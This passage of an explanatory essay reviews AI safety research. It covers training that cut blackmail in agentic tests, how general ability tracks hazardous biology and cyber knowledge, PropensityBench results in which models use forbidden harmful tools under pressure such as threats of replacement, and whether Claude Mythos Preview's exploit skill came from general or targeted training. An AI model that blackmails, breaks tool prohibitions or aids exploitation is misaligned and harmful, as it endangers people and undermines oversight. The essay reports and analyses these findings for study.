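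The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did the right thing, some 30 million tokens in all. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on new transcripts in which the model also discussed its values and its reasons for refusing reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

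A dataset of only 3 million tokens did as well as this much larger one, though it looked quite unlike the test. In its conversations, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, with no tools to use and no goal of its own to protect. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model, the rate was 19%.

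The two approaches also had different effects outside the test. Training on test-like dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on giving advice had the best overall score in those audits. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on the test is risky because it stops the test from revealing misbehaviour while leaving most of it in place.

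In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving admirably also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the material wasn't about blackmail or sabotage. Further reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement.

As in the insecure-code result, the reasons and character that the examples implied affected behaviour well outside them. The comparison is loose, though, because the insecure-code examples covered one activity and the advice covered many subjects. That variety may partly explain why the advice generalised better. Kutasov and colleagues found separately that more varied training environments helped. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, their tests cover a limited set of situations, and they say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

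*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment. Models received different documents about the values they were supposed to have, then went through identical alignment training. They ended up with different values, so someone who inspected only that last, narrow dataset could not have predicted which values a given model would adopt.

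## Do dangerous capabilities rise with general ability?

The transfer experiments followed individual models through extra training. Other researchers compare many finished models to see whether those that do best on ordinary tests also do best on tests of dangerous capabilities. To do this, they need a measure of general ability that works even when the models have taken different tests.

### How a capability index works

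A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark makes a poor yardstick, because new models soon get nearly everything right and older models may never have taken it. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score for a model's overall ability. The research group Epoch AI publishes a widely used one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which rests on one equation:

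expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's ability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope. A steep slope means that scores climb quickly once ability gets close to the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps every expected score between 0 and 100%.

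Ho and colleagues estimate an ability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. They fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4's expected score on WinoGrande is therefore σ(1.60), or 83%, and GPT-5's is σ(2.65), or 93%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, GPT-4's expected score would be σ(3 × (1.60 − 2.5)) = σ(−2.7), or 6%, and GPT-5's would be σ(3 × (2.65 − 2.5)) = σ(0.45), or 61%. The same difference in ability raises the expected score by 10 points on the easy benchmark and 55 points on the hard one.

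Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They searched by computer for the values that came closest to reproducing those scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI then rescales the ability estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

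The equation treats ability as a single number. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity, but it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounts for about 81% of the variation. The index is also better than most single benchmarks at predicting how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person.

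The equation's errors follow a pattern. Some Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A model can therefore be much better in one field than its general score suggests, and someone testing for danger needs to notice this. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for a few fields, including cybersecurity.

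### One ability or several?

Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Across about 15 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a programming benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

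Factor analysis looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain the whole pattern of scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation between models. In people taking intelligence tests, the general factor accounts for 40 to 50%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation between 156 models on ten benchmarks.

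These percentages are largely another way of stating the correlations. If ten benchmarks all correlated at 0.73, the first factor would account for (1 + 9 × 0.73) / 10 of the variation, or about 76%. The percentages also leave more room for specialisation than they seem to. When a general factor explains 75% of the variation on a test, the scores of models with equal general ability are still spread half as widely as those of all models, because the standard deviation falls only to the square root of 0.25, or 0.5, of its full value.

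The number of factors researchers find depends a lot on which tests they include. Ilić and Gignac suspected that their tests were too alike, and declined to call their factor general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a first component that explains 90% of the variation, but it covers only 19 models and five benchmarks. The five exclude MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge that had a correlation of just 0.04 with a programming test. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that an earlier study by Burnell and others found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component and a borderline second one, which separates models good at working as agents from those good at vision and mathematics.

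It is also unclear what the dominant factor measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is mostly a proxy for model size. Methods borrowed from psychology don't account for size because human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count. If Kearns is right, a developer could predict much of a model's general score from its size before testing it.

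### Hazardous knowledge

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) follow general ability. The WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, used as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. The study's larger aim was to find out which supposed measures of safety just measure ability, because a company could use them to present ordinary progress as safety progress.

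They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including tests of common sense, medicine and school mathematics. They measured each model's general ability with the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models, which captured 71% of the variation. They then computed the rank correlation between general ability and scores on each safety benchmark.

The published WMDP correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher number always means a safer model. A model that answers more WMDP questions correctly therefore gets a lower score. Undoing the reversal gives a positive correlation with hazardous knowledge.

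| WMDP subject | Safety score and general ability, as published | Hazardous knowledge and general ability | Hazardous knowledge and training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These correlations are high, but about what one would expect from any test of knowledge. General ability captured 71% of the variation in the 12 ordinary benchmarks, so a typical one correlates with it at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71). In this sample, WMDP behaved like another ordinary benchmark. General models had apparently learned hazardous facts the same way they learned medicine or geography.

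Those models are now old. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, maintains a public dashboard of test results for models released by nine companies over more than three years. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Epoch AI's index but draws only on biology. According to SecureBio, the leading models have passed the human-expert baselines and are still improving. One of its tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that by 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored twice as well as the experts on the text-only questions.

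Scores like these can understate a model's capability if refusals count as wrong answers. In one round of testing, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused to answer between 35 and 90% of the questions in two biology tests, but did better than a newer model on the questions they did answer.

Old tests can also hide recent progress. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks they consider relevant to real risks.

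The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly a threefold increase per year. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold per year, and two later models exceeded even that, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

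### The release-date problem

Models have improved at almost everything since 2019, so almost any two skills will correlate across a sample that spans several years. Epoch AI points this out about its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on nearly any test.

A partial correlation corrects for this by estimating how closely two skills go together among models released at the same time. Suppose that skill in chemistry and skill in hacking have a correlation of 0.8, and that each also has a correlation of 0.8 with release date. (These numbers are invented.) The partial correlation is then

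(0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.16 / 0.36 ≈ 0.44

One skill now accounts for about 20% of the variation in the other, compared with 64% before the correction.

The same correction could change what we conclude from Epoch AI's data. If each benchmark there also had a correlation of 0.8 with release date, which is only a guess, the correlation between benchmarks in the same category would fall from 0.79 to 0.42, and between benchmarks in different categories from 0.68 to 0.11. The uncorrected correlations suggest one general ability, while the corrected ones would suggest mostly separate skills that happened to improve over the same years.

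The corrected figure is not the right one for every question, however. Newer models may be better at both chemistry and hacking because they have more general ability. If so, correcting for date removes part of the effect the correction was meant to isolate. The uncorrected correlation is relevant to forecasting whether next year's models will be more dangerous than this year's, since that is a question about change over time, but the corrected one is more useful for deciding which of this year's models to test first.

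In the *Safetywashing* sample, size is a bigger concern than date. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and training compute (the amount of calculation used) predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as general ability did. *Safetywashing* reports a correlation of 0.965 between general ability and compute for base models, which have had no chat training, and describes the link in chat models as similarly strong. If we hold compute constant by putting 0.965 into the formula above, the correlation between general ability and hazardous knowledge drops to about zero in biology (−0.04) and chemistry (0.07), and to 0.24 in cybersecurity.

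This calculation is rough because it mixes two sets of models and the samples are small. General ability and compute are so closely linked here that the data can't show which one matters. But someone who knew only how much compute each model had used could have ranked these models by hazardous knowledge about as well as someone with 12 sets of test results.

### Only general models take these tests

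These studies cover only general models, mostly language models. In the invented table of 1,000 systems, this would mean comparing some of the 50 general systems with each other and leaving out the 950 narrow ones.

WMDP's questions are in English, so a system needs fairly broad language ability to take the test at all. A larger sample would still leave out systems like AlphaFold, which would get no score rather than a low one. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks before it will rate a model, and warns that highly specialised models may get low ratings despite being very capable in their own field. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that a specialised system is safe.

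A capability index also mixes breadth with depth. Nearly all the models in these samples can attempt every subject, and those with high ratings are better at most of them. In the grid from Morris and colleagues, they are at higher levels within the general column. The correlations support the claim that a strong general model probably has more dangerous knowledge than a weak one. To test whether narrow systems are safer, researchers would need to compare systems that are equally skilled in one dangerous field but differ widely in their other abilities.

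### Propensity and resistance to misuse

Even among general models, general ability is a poor guide to how a model behaves. *Safetywashing* found signs of this. General ability had a correlation of 0.82 with scores on a test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations. But its correlation with the safety score for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers, was −0.67, which means that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

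*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated tools to test what models would do if they had dangerous abilities. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation. Each gives a model a job and two tools that could finish it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain the damage it would do. The safe tool then fails every time, and the model receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about things like deadlines, financial losses or plans to replace it. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model uses the harmful tool at any point.

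| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

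Sehwag and colleagues compared these results with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was about 0.10, and they conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the more capable models were slightly safer or slightly less safe.) But the correlation is limited evidence for that conclusion, because with only 12 models, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6 would fit the result.

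Use of the forbidden tool did not consistently rise with general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its time, used it about as often as Qwen 3 8B, a small model. o3, another leading model, used it less than a seventh as often as Gemini. The models' answers about what they were allowed to do didn't predict use either, since they agreed more than 99% of the time that the harmful tool was off limits.

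The scores depend heavily on the set-up. Giving the harmful tool an innocent name, while keeping the same warning about its effects, raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%. The situation is also artificial, since a real engineer whose safe tool kept failing could ask a colleague or wait. The percentages don't measure how often these models would misbehave at work, but the differences between models under identical conditions are large enough to take seriously.

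Misuse also depends on how well a model resists people who want its help to do harm. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both knowledge and resistance in 12 commercial models released over 41 months. It measured knowledge with 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry, using a logistic equation much like Epoch AI's but with a floor of 25% for lucky guesses. Most of the questions cover ordinary science, but ranking the models on only the 304 hazard-specific questions gave nearly the same order. To test resistance, *FUSE* used an automated attacker that pressed each model over five rounds in 298 scenarios, adapting to the model's replies. A judge model scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

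Across 12 models, the correlation between knowledge and resistance to misuse was 0.557, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.88. Models with more knowledge may well be somewhat harder to misuse, but the sample is too small to be sure. Some pairs of models had similar levels of knowledge but differed greatly in resistance.

| Model | Correct answers in biology / chemistry | Resistance score | Replies that came back empty |
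|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.8% / 71.7% | 60.2 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78.2% / 75.7% | 89.9 | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.6% / 74.3% | 73.3 | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.5% / 77.5% | 95.8 | 2.3% |

Jin and colleagues highlight the first pair, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, which have almost identical estimates for knowledge but are 29.7 points apart in resistance. Much of that gap may come from a filter on the provider's servers rather than from the models. About two-thirds of Opus 4's replies came back empty, which suggests such a filter, and the scoring treats an empty reply as a successful refusal. In the 76 scenarios where every reply got through, Opus 4 scored 69.4, only nine points above DeepSeek-V3, though those scenarios may not be typical of the rest. Whether resistance comes from the model or a filter matters because a provider can change a filter at any time, and a filter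 does not stop someone who runs a downloaded or stolen copy of a model.

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro make a cleaner comparison. Both returned few empty replies, and Kimi K3 answered only two or three percentage points more of the questions correctly. But it scored 22.5 points higher on resistance.

Knowledge rose over time in every model family with more than one release. Resistance rose unevenly, from 65 to 96 across OpenAI's models but only from 60 to 73 across DeepSeek's. This difference seems to reflect developers' choices, because hazardous knowledge is a by-product of training a better model, while resistance takes additional work.

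Models that did comply gave answers of similar severity, with average judge scores between 69 and 78 out of 100. In each of those families, the newest model scored higher than the oldest. The judge rated answers about 18 points more harmful than three human experts did, so its scores are useful for ranking models but not as absolute measures of danger.

### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. Multiple-choice tests don't measure this, because they involve no person and no comparison with a search engine or a textbook.

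In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight AI companies had published about testing their models for biological-weapons risk, and found that four had published nothing. Some of the others used WMDP questions, many of which Ho and Berg thought resembled a science quiz. In another common test, the model has to find errors planted in published laboratory procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. None of these tests covers the manual skill that people acquire only by doing experiments, or the difficulty of getting access to an equipped laboratory without attracting attention. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, and note that many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

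Ho and Berg also point out that a model that fails these tests probably adds little to the danger, but a model that passes them might or might not add much. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said only that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. Ho and Berg considered the safeguards justified, even though they did not think the tests gave strong evidence that the model could enable an amateur to develop a biological weapon.

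In computer security, a model's knowledge can far exceed its practical skill. In a small pilot, Jin and colleagues gave three models 75 public multiple-choice questions on the subject, and all three, including GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, got more than 98% right. Yet the models AISI tested in early 2024 could complete only about a tenth of its apprentice-level hacking tasks. The two tests used different models and covered different material, but a near-perfect score on the questions is unlikely to have meant expert skill.

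Researchers can close much of that gap in cybersecurity by letting a model attack practice computers, because real attacks also happen on computers. This is harder in biology. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio has been moving from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. SecureBio's dashboard now includes tests of models working as agents. The most direct evidence would come from trials in which people do laboratory work with or without a model's help. Ho and Berg note that even these trials could mislead. A trial may overstate uplift if it supplies a laboratory that an attacker would have had to build, and understate it if the participants have less time and determination than a real attacker.

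## Did Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill come from general ability or targeted training?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general language model, Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to release it to the public, mainly because it was so good at breaking into software. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected companies and open-source developers that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before models this capable became common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company's safety policy did not require it to hold the model back.

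Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a company can produce a dangerous hacking tool by accident while trying to build a better general model, and general ability is a useful warning sign. If Anthropic had trained the model on cyberattacks, general ability would be a much less useful guide to when to expect the next jump.

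### How big the jump was

An attacker needs to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it, for instance by making the program run code the attacker chooses. Many flaws only crash the program, and achieving more than a crash usually takes specialist skill.

The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model two months earlier. The CyberGym scores come from the system card, and the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz results come from Carlini and colleagues. The last two rows come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

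| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering a known flaw from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | A working exploit, starting from known crashes | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| OSS-Fuzz | Taking control of a fully updated program | 0 programs | 10 programs |
| ExploitBench | Running the attacker's code, for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 flaws | 21 flaws |
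| ExploitGym | Running unauthorised code, for 898 flaws in widely used software | 15 flaws | 157 flaws |

Claude Mythos Preview's score on CyberGym, the test that requires the least exploitation, rose by about a quarter, while scores on the other tests rose at least tenfold. CyberGym rose less partly because its score was already near the maximum. The model also helped non-specialists a good deal. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

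The Firefox figure overstates the range of flaws the model can exploit, because almost every successful attempt relied on the same two. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two, the model produced a full exploit in only 4.4% of attempts, according to hugobowne's *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the system card. Mythos Preview still made at least partial progress in 85% of attempts, compared with 8% for Opus 4.6.

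AISI, the UK government institute, ran its own tests and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model completed 73% of its expert-level hacking tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

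Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch AI's general index. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so its April score was what the trend would have predicted for about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but both models were probably ahead of trend, and Mythos Preview probably by more.

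### Finding flaws was already common

Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measure exploiting flaws, and the evidence of a jump in finding them is much weaker. In February, Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source code without special instructions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). The security startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large body of code.

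The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, which was of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

However, after the model arrived, the number of serious flaws recorded by the 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into Project Glasswing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantages in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Its skill at exploitation probably contributes to both, since a working exploit proves that a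 flaw is real.

So the thing to explain is mainly a jump in exploitation.

### The case for targeted training

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, offered a different explanation on his blog soon after the announcement. He suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model a company had seriously trained with reinforcement learning to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. He calls this highly speculative and says he has "no inside information".

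Millidge's main evidence is the pattern of gains. Compared with the best existing models, Mythos Preview improved hugely on cybersecurity and substantially on software engineering, but less in most other areas, and existing models still beat it in a few. Millidge thinks that making the pretrained model bigger brings broad, modest gains, whereas a large gain in one field usually comes from a developer building practice tasks for it. He says this had already happened in mathematics and programming contests, and later in software engineering.

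He also argues that hacking suits reinforcement learning unusually well. There is plenty of free software to practise on, and having a computer check whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic had already built the secure environments it needed for training coding agents, and it had spent years testing its models' hacking skills for safety reasons. Turning those tests into training tasks would have taken little extra work.

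This shows that Anthropic could have trained the model on attacks and that the training would probably have worked, but not that Anthropic did so. The pattern of gains is also weaker evidence than it looks. Earlier models were already near the maximum score on some tests, so the new model couldn't improve much on those, but it had much more room to improve at exploitation.

### What Anthropic's documents add

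Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for security work. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) describes Claude's previous hacking skills as by-products of building useful assistants, but reports that a small team deliberately improved Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and repair flaws. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier, on many security tasks. This fairly directly supports Millidge's view that targeted work in this field produces results quickly.

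Anthropic also appears to have had a team for targeted cybersecurity training. *Research Engineer*, an Anthropic job advertisement, invites applicants to join a "Cybersecurity RL" (reinforcement learning) group, where they would design training environments for use in production training runs. The stated purpose is defensive, covering secure coding and fixing flaws. A job board carried the advertisement on 11 February 2026, 13 days before Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. Whoever got the job arrived too late to influence the model much, but the team seems to have existed already.

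In the system card, Anthropic says the model was trained on a mix of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by models, and then underwent "substantial post-training". That description doesn't mention cybersecurity, so it gives little evidence either way. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have *these capabilities*, but that could be true of a model that had practised finding and repairing flaws, as Sonnet 4.5 had, and then turned out to be good at exploiting them.

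Anthropic has been clearer about later models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks, so these two models are the closest thing to an experiment on the question. The next table compares them with Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview in June and which Anthropic rates as only modestly better at hacking. The figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

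| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model at least caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it took complete control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that gave a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

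Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench and Opus 5 produced 99, although Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of both models' training. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 succeeded in 52% of attempts, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview (181 out of 250). AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as good as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly secured networks. General improvement can therefore produce a jump about as large as the one that surprised people in April. This is the best evidence for Anthropic's explanation, and Millidge did not have it when he wrote.

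Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 somewhat supports Millidge's view. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as close to Mythos 5's underlying model in general intelligence, and ahead of it on some tests of coding and office work. Opus 5 finds flaws almost as well but is clearly behind at exploiting them. We would expect this gap if the Mythos models had received extra training in exploitation or something close to it. The gap could also come from model size. Opus 5 costs half as much to use, so it may be smaller, and smaller models might fall behind first on the longest and hardest tasks. The gap remained in September, when Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card.

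Leaving cyber tasks out of training also doesn't remove all related material. Opus 5 certainly learnt from ordinary code, which includes fixes for security flaws. If Anthropic trained it partly on text generated by earlier models, as it did with the Mythos models, it may also have learnt some of the earlier models' habits.

The two versions of Mythos Preview provide another clue. Some outside testers used an early version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is based on an industrial control system, in AISI's first evaluation, but the April version completed it in three of ten attempts. The two versions presumably shared the same pretraining, so much of the difference must come from later training. That supports Millidge's view that post-training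 mattered a lot, but more practice at ordinary programming might have had the same effect as practice at attacks.

### Why a spike fits both explanations

It may seem odd that a general improvement would show up so strongly in one skill. But an exploit needs many steps to go right in succession, so a small gain in reliability can make a large difference. Suppose that finding a flaw takes 3 steps and exploiting it takes 20, and that one mistake ruins the attempt. (These numbers are invented.)

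| Chance of getting each step right | Finds the flaw (3 steps) | Completes the exploit (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8³ = 51% | 0.8²⁰ = 1% |
| 95% | 0.95³ = 86% | 0.95²⁰ = 36% |

The model improves by the same amount at every step, but its success at finding flaws rises by two-thirds while its success at exploiting them rises about thirtyfold. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so this calculation is only rough, but the pattern resembles the real results. Targeted training would produce the same pattern for a simpler reason, because the model would have practised exploitation.

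If Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general ability, the model should also have improved sharply on other long tasks that leave little room for error and that nobody had trained it for, and its overall ability should have been ahead of trend. If the skill came from training on attacks, the model should be better at hacking than its general ability would suggest.

Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index shows overall ability improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where one divides the timeline. The estimate is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough for a model this capable, and Anthropic warns that a different choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker. The company credits the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, but has kept the details secret.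 Those advances might have been in pretraining, reinforcement learning or something else.

Millidge thinks a much larger pretrained model also contributed to Mythos Preview's hacking skill, so his account is compatible with faster overall progress. GPT-5.5's position above the trend is equally ambiguous, because Anthropic and OpenAI might both have benefited from general progress, or both might have started to train on attacks.

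A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with security tasks and one without, and compare them. Anthropic may have done something like this, but it has published no such comparison for Mythos Preview. Given the Opus 5 results, it seems most likely that general progress would have produced a large jump anyway, and that training on defensive security may have added to it. Mythos Preview may also have been trained on attacks themselves, though the evidence can be explained without that.

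### Specialised hacking systems

Narrow systems could find and exploit software flaws long before language models could. In August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven automated systems attacked one another's software and repaired their own, with no human help. The winner, Mayhem, combined random testing with mathematical analysis of the possible paths through a program. David Brumley, who helped build Mayhem, later co-created ExploitBench.

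Mayhem was narrow in every sense. It could do nothing outside software security, and its ability within that field was limited. The contest ran on a simplified operating system that DARPA had built for it, and Mayhem then finished last in a hacking contest against human teams. A narrow system could still be dangerous in principle, but Mayhem was much less dangerous than a model that can write exploits for a current web browser.

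By DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in the summer of 2025, teams were building specialised systems on top of general language models, including Claude. These systems searched millions of lines of code for flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is also a specialised version of a general model. Epoch AI's index includes its result on CyberGym, but Epoch AI considers that test essentially saturated, so the result is weak evidence of how much the specialisation adds.

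Meta built its Code World Model (CWM) to write code and reason about what code does, a field close to hacking. CWM has 32 billion parameters and competes with larger models on software engineering tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how the company tested CWM's hacking ability before releasing the model for anyone to download. Meta compared it with three other open models: Qwen3-Coder, which is also a coding specialist, and Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, which are general models. Each model had ten attempts at every practical challenge.

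| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity (WMDP) | 63.6% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 61.4% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges (Cybench, 40) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Practice computers fully taken over (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's own exploitation challenges (12) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

CWM did no better overall than the other models, and neither coding specialist stood out from the general models. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic gave it, on every attempt. Meta concluded that releasing CWM would not meaningfully add to the existing risk. However, Meta's tests gave the models only basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt, and did not cover what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning CWM on hacking. That omission matters if Millidge is right about how well such training works.

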